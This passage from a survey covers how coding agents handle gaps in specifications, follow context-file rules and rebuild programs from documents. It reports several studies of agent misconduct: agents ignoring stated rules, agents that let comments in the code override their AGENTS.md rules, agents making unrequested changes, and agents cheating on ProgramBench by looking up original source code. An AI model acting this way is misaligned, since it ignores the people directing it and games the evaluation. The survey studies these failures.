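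The method tends to miss gaps, so they may be a bigger problem, relative to disobedience to clear rules, than these figures suggest. It counts only failures that a developer noticed and mentioned in the chat. A developer who sees an agent break a stated rule has an obvious reason to object, but one who never thought about payments won't notice the omission until a customer complains, probably long after the session. The model also couldn't determine a cause for 27% of the episodes, and the causes it did name matched the human experts' only 72% of the time. The 15.4% is therefore best read as an estimate of the share of reported failures that came from gaps.

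Only 9.3% of the episodes ended in a visible fix, and 91% of those fixes came after the developer objected. The agent corrected itself in 3%.

### Can an agent judge a design?

A clarifying question usually concerns one fact the user already knows, but reviewing a design also means deciding whether the required behavior makes sense. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tests this with 58 proposals for changes to seven large open-source projects, including Linux, Python and Kubernetes, which runs programs across many computers. The maintainers of such projects discuss major changes in public before anyone builds them. An agent receives the original proposal, the code and earlier discussions, then lists the proposal's flaws and suggests revisions. Models compare this list with 1,726 criteria drawn from the human reviewers' comments.

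One Kubernetes proposal was supposed to stop jobs from blocking one another. Suppose two jobs each need four graphics processors, and there are only four. If each job reserves two, both wait forever. The proposal would start all parts of a job together or none of them, but it still reserved processors one at a time. Even if an agent had implemented it perfectly, the two jobs could still have blocked each other.

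The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting, scored 0.447 out of 1, and all 23 configurations tested failed the same 35.6% of the criteria. Omissions made up 58% of the flaws that reviewers had raised, but agents found only 22.8% of them on average, the lowest rate for any kind of flaw. Agents were better at spotting ambiguities and inconsistencies in the proposal's text. Even when they found a flaw, they met only 47% of the criteria for fixing it.

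The score measures agreement with the reviewers, so it may understate what agents can do. An agent gets no credit for a real flaw that the reviewers missed, and a perfect score requires matching the combined judgment of about 15 people per discussion, which a single expert would probably fail to do too. The low score for omissions is harder to attribute to the scoring, because people familiar with the project did notice those gaps. Agents used 36% to 65% of their tool calls to inspect code and only 6% to 16% to consult past discussions, which often record why the project rejected other designs.

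### Comparing the remedies

When *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) supplied GPT-5.6 Sol with the facts missing from descriptions of research methods, the share of the model's programs that passed every test rose from 45% to 85%. But the researchers already knew which facts were missing. In practice, someone has to work out which questions would uncover them, and many possible questions are useless.

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of finding what a specification leaves out. Each method could ask up to five questions per puzzle, on the ClarifyCodeBench puzzles and on 80 complete puzzles that needed no questions. The table gives averages over four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The number of needless questions is calculated from the published precision.

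| Method | Gaps found | Needless questions per gap found | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides whether to ask | 19% | 1.4 | None |
| A second agent reviews that decision | 24% | 2.0 | Another model call at each step |
| Compare several programs and ask where they differ | 28% | 5.0 | Several programs and test runs |
| CONTRA | 38% | 1.2 | Six programs for each question it tests |

A model that decides for itself when to ask questions interrupts the developer least, but it can ask only about gaps it notices. GPT-5.5 found only 15% of the gaps this way, although most of its questions were good. The second agent in this comparison used the same model as the first, so it may well have missed similar gaps.

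Comparing programs generated from the same specification reveals gaps that the model doesn't flag but fills differently from one attempt to the next. It misses gaps that the model fills the same way every time, which Richter and Papadakis found to be common. Programs can also differ because one has a bug, and the developer then gets a question about a specification that was already clear.

CONTRA reverses the order by first listing possible questions, each with two plausible answers. It drops questions that are irrelevant or that the text already answers, then writes three programs for each remaining answer. It keeps a question only if the two groups of programs give different results on the same input. For example, if the question is whether a limit of five includes the first request, programs in one group should send five requests to a server that always fails, and those in the other should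 send six. This test removes many needless questions, but it can't find gaps missing from the list, which covered only about half of the known gaps even before CONTRA chose which questions to ask.

Questions also burden the user, but a team can partly control how many the model asks. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs on tool-use tasks. When they told it that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124, which still produced about two-thirds of the improvement that the 266 did.

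An option that takes less work is to have the agent list its assumptions with the finished code. *AssumptionMiner* does this, then rewrites only the parts that depend on an assumption the developer rejects. In the login example, the developer accepted four assumptions and changed the password method from MD5. But the list can include only assumptions the model identifies, and the developer has to know that MD5 is a bad choice to reject it.

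Asking an agent to review the whole specification costs little compared with an engineer's time. In the *SLR-Eval* tests, Opus 5.5 cost about $4.70 per proposal at its highest setting, and a cheaper setting achieved 61% of that setting's score for $0.47. Software can sometimes prove a contradiction instead of just giving an opinion. *SpecGuard* (2026) translates a task's description and its tests separately into formal statements, then tries to prove that no program could satisfy both. It detected up to 73% of the conflicts in its benchmark and proved up to 51%. This method can't detect a wrong requirement if the tests repeat the mistake.

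A prototype lets people react to behavior they wouldn't have thought to describe. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) points out that agents can now build several prototypes cheaply, so people can compare them before settling the requirements. In a user study, *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) found that people with an AI prototyping assistant produced screen components that satisfied the written user stories better on average, though not for every story. The study rated how well designs met known requirements, not how many unknown ones they revealed. Prototypes should help most with things people can see, such as pagination. A demonstration of a payment page wouldn't show how it handles a lost connection unless somebody thought to cut the connection at the right moment.

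Some gaps will remain after all of these methods have been used. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that nobody can generally certify that written requirements cover everything people need from a system that keeps changing. It recommends treating agent-written software as possibly compromised, limiting the harm it can do, and revising the requirements with evidence from actual use. For example, a shop could hold any second charge for the same order until a person has checked it. To add this safeguard, somebody would still have to anticipate duplicate charges, but not the lost confirmation that causes them.

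## Getting the agent to follow written rules

A developer who has found the gap in the retry sentence can close it by adding one line to a context file, "never retry a payment," but the line works only if the agent follows it. Broken rules were the most common complaint in the sessions that Tang and colleagues examined. The usual measure of how well agents follow rules is the compliance rate, the share of applicable cases in which an agent's output follows a given instruction.

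### Why a model may not apply a rule it has read

A rule in a context file is a few words in a long prompt. The program the model writes also depends on the user's request, other instructions, the project's existing code and the habits the model learned in training, any of which can outweigh the rule.

Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, gives the example of a rule in the instructions for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, that the parameter of a short function should have parentheses only where the language needs them. An agent may still write "(event) =>" where "event =>" would do, because many of the projects in its training data use the parentheses. Sharma separates cases like this, where a habit or a short-term goal overrides the rule, from cases where the model does not attend to the rule while it writes, although the finished code looks the same in both.

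The payment rule could fail in both ways. Suppose the project already has a function that sends every request and retries any that fail. The easiest way to add a payment is to call that function, and an agent that does so breaks the rule without writing any retry code.

An agent may also overlook a rule when given many others, or follow it less closely as it writes more code. Researchers have tested both possibilities.

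### What agents did in real projects

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared the instructions in context files with code that agents had contributed to 268 public projects. The study used 621 versions of these files and 6,541 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex, and matched each commit with the version in force at the time.

A language model extracted 14,902 possible instructions from the files, about 24 per file. More than half were unusable because they were not explicit, didn't ask for a concrete action, or would leave no trace in the finished code, such as an instruction to run the linter (a program that checks code for style and likely mistakes). For each of the remaining 6,552, a second model wrote ten checking scripts and ten pairs of invented commits. One commit in each pair followed the instruction and the other broke it. The researchers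 accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another script largely agreed with it. This gave them scripts for 4,123 instructions, 2,053 of which applied to at least one real commit.

The mean compliance rate was 59.8%, but few instructions had a rate near that. In the commits where each instruction applied, agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions, never followed 37.3%, and sometimes followed the other 8.3%. A team that checks only a few rules could easily pick ones that its agent always follows and learn nothing about the rest.

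| Type of instruction | Instructions checked | Mean compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Building and running the program | 62 | 69.9% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process, such as the format of commit messages | 50 | 34.0% |

Most of these differences are uncertain. Only the one between implementation details and testing stayed statistically significant when the researchers left out instructions with few applicable commits. The figure for architecture comes from 40 instructions, but it should still worry anyone who hopes an architecture document will keep a generated codebase organized. Copilot's mean rate was 66.0%, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. However, the files written for each agent contain different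 instructions, so Copilot's may have been easier to follow.

The split between "always" and "never" is partly a result of small samples. The median instruction applied to three commits, and 540 applied to only one, which forces the rate to 0% or 100%. But among the 819 instructions with at least five applicable commits, 86.2% still had a rate of 0% or 100%.

Faulty scripts are a bigger problem. One of the researchers read 94 of the accepted scripts and found that only 71.3% faithfully implemented their instruction. The most common fault was treating an example in the context file, such as a particular file name, as a requirement. A script with that fault will fail nearly every commit, so agents may have followed some instructions that they appear never to follow. In the worst case, if every unfaithful script wrongly gave a rate of zero, these scripts would account for about three-quarters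 of the "never" group.

Other errors push the figures up. Most of the scripts report compliance when they find nothing relevant to check, and an agent may comply with an instruction only because it would have written the code that way anyway. Voria and colleagues couldn't determine which errors were larger overall. The study is good evidence that agents repeatedly ignore some clear rules, but the 37.3% could be far from the true figure.

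The age of the evidence is also unclear. The study names the three agents but not the models they ran on, and it doesn't date the commits. Its context files come from a 2025 collection, so models from that year or earlier probably wrote the commits.

### Following instructions without solving more tasks

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, were more positive about whether agents follow instructions but less positive about whether doing so helps. They tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from smaller projects whose developers had added context files. They ran the agents without a context file and with a model-generated one, and on the smaller projects also with the developers' own files.

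Generated files lowered the share of tasks solved by 0.5% in the well-known projects and 2% in the smaller ones, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant. Generated files also raised costs by 20% and 23%, and these increases were statistically significant. Based on the published figures, the developers' files raised costs by about 19% on average.

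The agents did act on the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't. They also ran more tests and searched and read more of the project, which helps explain the extra cost. Overviews of the project didn't seem to help. Three of the four models put one in nearly every file they generated, but agents that had a context file didn't find the relevant code any sooner.

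This is consistent with the results from real commits, because the two studies mostly looked at different instructions. Running a command leaves no trace in a commit, so Voria and colleagues had to exclude many of the instructions that Gloaguen and colleagues could observe. Command counts also show that a file influences the agent, but not that the agent complies every time. Even with an average of 1.6 uses per task, the agent may never have used uv in some tasks.

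Following the rules doesn't necessarily raise the success rate either, because the tests for a bug fix check whether the bug is gone. They seldom check whether the new code uses the project's preferred names, and they probably wouldn't detect a retried payment. The experiment is good evidence against using a context file to make an agent better at fixing bugs, but weak evidence about whether the file helps control how the agent fixes them. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the file to requirements that the agent can't find elsewhere in the project, such as unusual conventions.

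The effect on cost may also vary more than their results suggest. Voria and colleagues cite a study by Lulla and colleagues in which agents ran for 28.6% less time and used 16.6% fewer tokens on projects with an AGENTS.md file.

### One simple rule in a long session

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) studied an unambiguous rule. A CLAUDE.md file told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Without the file, agents added the comment to none of 1,669 functions, so the comments in sessions with the file must have come from the rule.

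The experiment covered 1,650 sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. McMillan varied four features that developers often worry about in these files. Sonnet 4.6 obeyed the rule in about 63% of functions.

| Feature | Versions tested | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | Five positions from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
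| Number of files | One, two and four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule in another file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of the four factors had a statistically detectable effect. The evidence for no effect is strongest for length and contradictions, while the position of the rule or the number of files could still make a difference of up to about six percentage points. The result for contradictions is the strangest, because the second file told the agent to put no comments inside functions except documentation, yet the agent kept adding the comment about as often as before.

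These results suggest that rearranging a context file of ordinary length is a poor use of time if the aim is better compliance. They don't show that developers can let the file grow without limit. The test used at most 500 lines and one rule that requires no thought, so it would be unlikely to reveal the problems that OpenAI's team had with its single large AGENTS.md.

The task mattered far more. Sonnet 4.6 followed the rule in about 83% of functions on two tasks that each needed little more than one function. It followed the rule in 71.3% of functions when building a new analytics page but only 45.1% when reworking an existing sidebar, although both tasks involved a similar number of functions. The sidebar was the only task that mainly changed existing code, so it isn't clear whether working on existing code caused the lower rate.

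Compliance also fell as the agent wrote more code. On average, each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6%. If an agent starts at 80%, its odds are 4 to 1, and after 14 more functions they are

4 × 0.944¹⁴ ≈ 1.8 to 1,

or a compliance rate of about 64%. The real decline was much less even than this. In the analytics task, the rate for one kind of file, which held the components of the page, fell from 98% over the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onward. Another task showed no steady decline at all. In sessions where the agent broke the rule, the first omission typically came at the fourth function, which is too early to blame entirely on a long session. McMillan noticed the decline while analyzing the data and hadn't planned to test for it, so it needs repeating.

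A rule about every function is broken if the agent misses even one. By that standard, the results are much worse than 63%. Of the 1,150 Sonnet sessions with the rule, 394 had no omissions, and the published counts imply that at least 378 of those were on the two small tasks. So at most 16 of the 690 sessions on the three larger tasks, or about 2%, complied fully. A missing comment harms nobody, but if an agent follows the payment rule in only nine places out of ten, its program can still charge a customer twice.

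A more capable model doesn't necessarily follow rules more reliably. Given the same file, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the rule in 54.9% of functions, compared with 67.7% for Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, but it ran on a newer version of Claude Code that let it reason for longer, so the improvement may not be due to the model. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues at Meta (2026) used a model to look for misbehavior in developers' sessions with coding agents. It flagged failures to follow instructions in 18.7% of Sonnet 4.5's sessions and 13.2% of Opus 4.5's, and unrequested changes in 6.6% and 5.2%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are newer than all of these and may well do better.

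### How many rules a model can follow at once

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) introduced IFScale, perhaps the best-known test of how well models follow many simultaneous instructions. A model has to write a business report that includes up to 500 specified words, and a program counts how many appear. The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when given 500.

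That limit has since risen much higher. In May 2026, the software company Arize repeated the test with newer models. They all included all 500 words, so Arize had to extend the list to thousands. In Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000 words, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss some at about 750. Some models failed in new ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes spent its whole output budget on reasoning and produced little or no report, and GPT-5.5 occasionally stopped partway and explained that the request was impractical.

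A typical context file has far fewer instructions than this, about 24 in a count of real projects, so the number of rules alone probably doesn't explain why a current model would ignore one. Sonnet 4.6 broke a single trivial rule in over a third of functions. The difference may be in how the model has to use the instruction. The words in IFScale are the whole task, and the model can work through them one by one, whereas a rule in a context file applies repeatedly while the model is working on something else, and the model has to recognize each occasion.

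*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) offers some support for this. GPT-4o mini, a much older model, received a list of rules for replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. It made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to 37 or 38 rules, but with only about half as many rules when every word in the text had to be replaced. How often the rules apply can therefore matter as much as the number of rules.

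Instructions also vary in difficulty. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gave GPT-4o one rule at a time for writing short programs. The model always included a license notice, but it kept to a limit on line length only 87% of the time and a rule about the length of variable names 79% of the time. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions from working agent applications. These instructions averaged 1,723 words and about 12 requirements each. According to Kutomanov, even the best model fully satisfied fewer than 30% of the instructions.

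Small error rates add up when every rule matters. By the pⁿ formula from the first section, a model that has a 99% chance of following each of 80 independent rules has only a 45% chance of following them all. A 95% chance of following them all would require about 99.94% on each rule. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), which tested five models with 10 to 160 rules, Kutomanov reports that by 80 rules almost no answer followed them all, whatever the format of the list.

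### When the code argues against the rule

Some rules require actions that a model has learned to avoid. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, put such rules in an AGENTS.md file and gave each agent 12 requests in a row. In one project, the file required the agent to export customer records without anonymizing them, under an agreement that allowed this. In some runs, the code included comments opposing the rule, ranging from suggestions worded like a colleague's tips to statements that the legal department had banned such exports with immediate effect.

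GPT-5 mini broke the export rule almost every time when the comments were present and never when they were absent. In a payment service, the rule was to save time by relying on an earlier login check instead of repeating it before sensitive operations. With comments urging more security, GPT-5 mini broke this rule more often as the session went on, and by the ninth request it did so in all ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke rules without such comments, but it also broke the export rule with them.

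The agents mostly followed rules that favored security or privacy, despite arguments in the comments for speed or convenience. But Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes stopped anonymizing records after reading comments about how useful the full data would be.

Many people would welcome some of these violations. Another rule, for example, required the agent to write passwords directly into the code, which is bad practice. A comment about a legal ban also looks like a newer instruction, and a careful human programmer would at least stop to ask about it. But a context file has little authority if anyone who can add a comment to the code can overrule it. Someone with no bad intentions could undermine the payment rule by commenting that lost orders are costing the company money and every request must get through.

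The test covered three small models, with ten runs of each setup, and used rules that forced a choice between two values. It didn't measure how often such conflicts come up in ordinary projects.

### Repeating the rule

When a rule loses influence during a session, repeating it may help. Kutomanov reviews several experiments in which this worked for chatbots. In MMMT-IF, models answered questions over as many as 20 turns while following up to six formatting requirements introduced during the conversation. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the prompt raised compliance by an average of 22.3 percentage points, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in finding the requirements in the conversation. In Mittal's experiments, repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%.

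Coding sessions are longer than conversations and contain much more. McMillan recommends having the harness repeat the rule to the agent during the session, but didn't test this. The closest test is of a system at Meta that Nanda and colleagues describe. Every few steps, a second model reads the session record. If it finds that the agent has strayed from its instructions, got stuck in a loop or repeatedly misused a tool, it adds a correction to the conversation.

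Agents recovered in 91% of the sessions that needed one correction, which is the most optimistic figure for this system. A language model judged the recoveries, and there is no comparison with similar sessions that went uncorrected, although some agents recovered before their correction arrived. A random sample of sessions in which the system looked for problems but sent no corrections allows a fairer comparison. The system found problems in 18.6% of its checks in those sessions, compared with 15.1% in sessions where it also sent corrections. In a separate trial, engineers had to step in 4.2% less often.

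These gains are real but small. In a sample of sessions where the agent didn't recover, the most common reason, at 37%, was that it ignored the correction. A reminder is more text in the prompt, and the agent can fail to follow it just as it failed to follow the original rule.

### Turning rules into automatic checks

A more reliable remedy is to take the decision away from the model. Sharma's system, ContextCov, uses language models to translate an AGENTS.md file into small programs before the agent starts work. Some of these programs block commands that the file forbids and show the agent which rule it broke. Others search the code for forbidden patterns, or check how parts of the program depend on each other and reject dependencies that the architecture doesn't allow. When a rule requires judgment, a model reviews the code, but it can only issue a warning.

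Sharma tested the system on 300 bug-fixing tasks in 12 Python projects, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. All the agents had the AGENTS.md file in their prompts. One group got nothing else, a second also got criticism from another model, and a third also got the results of ContextCov's checks. The second and third groups had up to five rounds to correct their work.

| What the agent had besides the file | Final code with no violations | Tasks solved |
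|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Reviews by another model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Automatic checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The checks eliminated forbidden commands and architectural violations, so all the remaining violations concerned patterns in the code. The agents also solved slightly more tasks, which suggests that the strict rules did not get in their way.

The 88.3% is not comparable with the 59.8% from real commits because it is the share of tasks that ended without any violation, rather than the average rate for a single rule. The rules also came from files that a model generated for the test, based on each project's existing documentation.

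More importantly, the study counted violations with ContextCov's own checks, whose results the agents in the third group had already seen. The comparison shows that agents can satisfy a check when they get several chances and a precise error message, which is valuable if the check is right. People who examined 384 of the violations that the checks had reported in existing code agreed with 83% of them. The study doesn't include a similar sample of code that had passed, so it doesn't show how many violations the checks miss.

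The reviewing model's results showed no such improvement. It reported no problems in 29.2% of the final code from agents that had only the file, and in 30.1% of the code from agents with automatic checks. Either it flagged matters that the rules don't cover, or the checks capture only part of what the rules mean. But models are not very dependable judges of compliance. In *When Instructions Multiply*, according to Kutomanov, a model judged that 65.7% of answers followed all ten of their instructions, while a program found that 21.3% did.

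The 50.3% for code that another model had reviewed deserves little weight. The paper gives the same figures for this group under ContextCov's checks and under the reviewer's verdict, with 151 of 300 results free of problems and an average of 1.01 problems each. An exact match on both figures is unlikely and may be an error.

Translating a rule into a check also forces someone to settle what it means. ContextCov turns the instruction "use pnpm", which names a tool for installing packages, into a ban on three rival tools throughout the project. The developer may have meant to ban only one of them, or to apply the rule in only one folder. This strictness is deliberate, because Sharma would rather block a permitted command than miss a forbidden one. The developer can read the check and correct any misunderstanding, which is much harder when the interpretation is hidden inside a model.

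Many rules are hard to turn into scripts. In the study of real commits, scripts existed for 28% of the possible instructions. If 71.3% of those scripts were faithful, about a fifth of the possible instructions had a sound check. The model that wrote the scripts was small, and a stronger one would probably do better. But no model can write a precise check for "keep the design clean" until somebody defines "clean."

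The payment rule falls between these extremes. A dependency check could forbid payment code from using the function that retries requests. It would catch the shortcut of calling that function, no matter how long the session had lasted or what the comments said. But it would miss a retry loop that the agent wrote inside the payment code itself. To catch that, somebody would have to run the program against a simulated bank that takes the money but loses the confirmation, and then count the charges.

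## Generating a whole program, and generating it again

A check for duplicate charges covers one rule, but a complete program has to satisfy hundreds at once. Grove's argument depends on whether current agents can build such a program from a document alone, and whether they would build an equivalent one the next time, because a team that keeps only the specification has to be able to regenerate the program from it.

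### Seventeen projects from a document

*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the strictest recent test of the first question. Each of its 17 tasks starts with an empty folder and two documents. The requirements document describes what the program must do, including in boundary cases and when something goes wrong. The interface contract fixes the names, arguments, return values and errors that other programs will rely on. The agent decides everything else. It has two hours and may write and run its own tests. After it submits the program, the evaluators run hidden tests and give credit only if every test passes.

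The documents are very precise. One task is to build a reader for TOML, a format for configuration files. The reader must let users supply their own function for converting decimal numbers. Under the requirements, whole numbers must not go through this function, so it converts the value in "b = 1.0" but leaves "a = 1" alone. The requirements also specify the kind of error the reader must produce if the function returns a list.

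The tasks cover six programming languages, and each configuration (a model combined with a harness) tried every task once. Four of the models ran both in their developer's own harness (Codex or Claude Code) and in OpenCode, an open-source one.

| Model | Tasks solved in its developer's harness | Tasks solved in OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 14 |
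| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not tested | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not tested | 7 |

The other eight configurations solved between one and eight tasks. The 17 attempts behind GPT-6 Astra's best result cost about $81, or less than $5 each. DeepSeek's 17 attempts cost $3.36 altogether.

So the best agents can usually build a complete program of this size from a good document, but most teams should expect worse results from their own specifications. The researchers worked backwards from finished open-source projects, so they already knew what each program did. They then had an agent attempt every task, and corrected the documents and tests until a review found no more defects. The review checked, among other things, that the documents stated every behavior the tests examined. So most of the gaps found in ordinary specifications were gone before the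 evaluation began.

The models may also have memorized some of the programs. The first 11 tasks come from well-known projects that were very likely in the models' training data. The researchers changed the names, but a model could still recognize a project from its behavior. According to the published counts, the 18 configurations succeeded in 51% of their attempts at these 11 tasks and 31% at the six later ones, though the later tasks may simply be harder. If an agent gets a rule right because it memorized the original code, its success is not evidence that the document controlled the result.

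### Why most failures are near misses

Of the 306 runs, 172 failed. In 51 of these, the hidden tests never gave a complete result, usually because the agent ran out of time or ended its session without submitting anything. The other 121 failures were finished programs that failed at least one test, and 95 of them passed at least 90% of the tests. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 387 of the 388 tests.

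The product rule from the first section explains why near misses are so common. Suppose a program has 200 independent requirements and the agent meets each with a probability of 99%. It will break two of them on average, and the probability of a fully correct program is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%.

At 99.9% per requirement, the probability rises to 82%. An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes therefore goes from usually missing a few requirements to usually meeting them all. The agent's own tests may not catch the last few mistakes, since they will probably leave out the same rules the agent missed.

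But real failures are correlated, both within a program and between programs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) provides some of the best evidence. The researchers repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote a program from the same specification. The program uses radar points to determine whether to launch a missile interceptor. This time, agents wrote 69 versions, using 23 models and three programming languages. The researchers kept the 48 versions that passed 200 screening tests and ran each on a million random inputs.

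The 48 versions failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs, yet 27 of them got every input right. If failures on different inputs were independent, a program with that average failure rate would have practically no chance of doing so. But failures tend to cluster in some programs, because one wrong formula can cause hundreds of them. Fully correct programs are therefore more common than the product rule predicts.

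Different agents also made the same mistakes. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the versions had failed independently. In 121 of the 210 pairs where both versions had some failures, the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs, often despite using different models or programming languages.

Most of these failures involved two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points lie almost in a straight line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Many models share this geometric mistake, and a clearer specification might not have prevented it. In two other conditions, the specification was ambiguous because it allowed two ways of measuring an angle that are mathematically equivalent but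 give different answers in borderline cases under the rounding rule.

Shared mistakes limit the benefit of building a program several times. When Ron and colleagues grouped the versions in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 with little extra work. But some groups still failed on 419 inputs, because two versions with the same mistake outvote one that is right.

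### How quickly the scores have risen

A year ago, agents were much worse at building complete programs. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) tested them on rebuilding 104 Python libraries from documents that averaged 18,800 tokens. In December 2025 the best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, passed 40.2% of the tests on average, and no model completed more than five libraries. Many programs failed because their files didn't work together. GPT-5 never declared the work finished in 84.5% of the tasks, usually because it stopped to wait for user input when no user was present.

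By November 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 75.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 56.8%, according to *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026). These scores include partial credit, so the share of libraries that work completely could be much lower.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives agents much less in writing. They receive a program that they can run but not read, along with its user documentation, and have to write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. When the benchmark came out in May 2026, none of the nine models tested fully reproduced any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the hidden tests for 3% of the programs. Within a week, Lieret (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had become the first model to solve one of the tasks.

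By October, researchers were using teams of agents. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents did better on *ProgramBench* than a single agent, but cost three to seven times as much. The extra agents were most useful before coding began, when they could try out different parts of the original program. A lead agent that delegated only this exploration and planning did as well as one that delegated every stage, at half the cost.

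Much cheaper agents could also do some of the exploring, but they lowered the score when they wrote the code. On Commit0, by contrast, a benchmark that supplies the file layout, function outlines and tests, extra agents helped most with writing code. Most of the difficulty of building a program like those in *ProgramBench* therefore seems to come from finding out what the program has to do.

### When an existing program supplies the specification

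*ProgramBench* compares running the original program to asking a product manager what should happen in a particular case. Running the program is unusually helpful because it already embodies a decision about every open choice. If our developer had a working version of the retry program, an agent could connect it to a server that always fails and count the requests, instead of guessing what "up to five times" means.

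An agent may also copy an existing program instead of writing its own. When the researchers gave agents internet access but told them not to cheat, a panel of judge models flagged suspected cheating in 20% to 36% of the tasks attempted by the three stronger models. Most of it was looking up the original source code. The judges often disagreed, so these rates are rough, but they were high enough that the researchers blocked internet access in the main test.

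Two famous projects from early 2026 also relied heavily on existing software. At Anthropic, Nicholas Carlini had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler of about 100,000 lines, which could compile the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The agents had existing collections of compiler tests and an established compiler, GCC, for comparison. When the kernel didn't work, Carlini's test system had GCC compile most of the kernel's files and the new compiler the rest. If the kernel then worked, the new compiler must have compiled one of GCC's files incorrectly in the earlier attempt.

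Cursor, which makes a code editor, had its agents write a web browser with more than a million lines of code. The web has detailed public standards, a large shared collection of tests, and several working browsers that show how a page should look.

These projects are good evidence that agents can write very large programs when they have a reliable way to find out what each part should do. They are much weaker evidence about a new billing system. It doesn't exist yet, so nobody can run it to settle a question about it, and its rules may exist only in one company's documents and its staff's memories.

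### An agent that rebuilds itself

Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, tried a much smaller program, a simple coding agent, without an existing version to copy. A language model had written the 926-word specification, which covered the agent's commands, its error handling and the loop in which it calls tools. Claude Code received the specification and the instruction "implement the spec in a single python file", and produced a working agent. Monperrus then gave that agent the same specification and instruction, and it wrote a second working agent. Monperrus checked both agents by hand and made no manual edits to the first.

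Compiler writers do something similar when they use a compiler to compile its own source code. Monperrus concludes from this comparison that a team should keep and review the specification, and that the code is disposable.

The experiment supports only a weaker conclusion. Both agents had to satisfy the same 926-word specification, which leaves many choices open. A coding agent can also be a short, conventional program that calls a language model, and neither agent had to rebuild the model.

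One success shows that a specification can be enough for an agent to rebuild itself, but not how often this works. Even counting both builds, a process that succeeds 22% of the time would succeed twice in a row about one time in twenty (0.22² ≈ 0.05). Monperrus acknowledges that the method may not extend to much longer specifications, and reports that earlier and smaller models produced programs that didn't run or behaved incorrectly. The company StrongDM has published Attractor, a specification of about 34,900 words, without any code, which at least shows that some engineers are willing to rely on the method at a larger scale.

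Monperrus also suggests testing a specification by giving it to two models and checking whether their programs behave the same. A difference may well reveal an ambiguity. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because in the missile experiment that Monperrus worked on with Ron and Baudry, many of the programs agreed on wrong answers.

### The same text, the same model

A second build can differ from the first for three reasons. The model may write a different program from the same text, someone may have reworded the text without intending to change its meaning, or the team may have switched to a new model. Our standard for reliable control requires both builds to be acceptable to the author, but their code and the details of their behavior can differ.

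*Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) measured the first kind of variation by running Claude Opus 4.6 seven times with identical settings. The programs had 10 to 17 files and about 790 to 1,320 lines. Their hand-written CSS, the code that controls how a web page looks, ranged from 41 to 626 lines. The programs differed much less in how well they worked, with scores between 38 and 42, and the larger ones were not clearly better or worse.

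Developers can't rely on lowering the model's randomness to reduce variation, because that setting is unavailable or discouraged on these Claude models. Having the model reason for longer did reduce variation.

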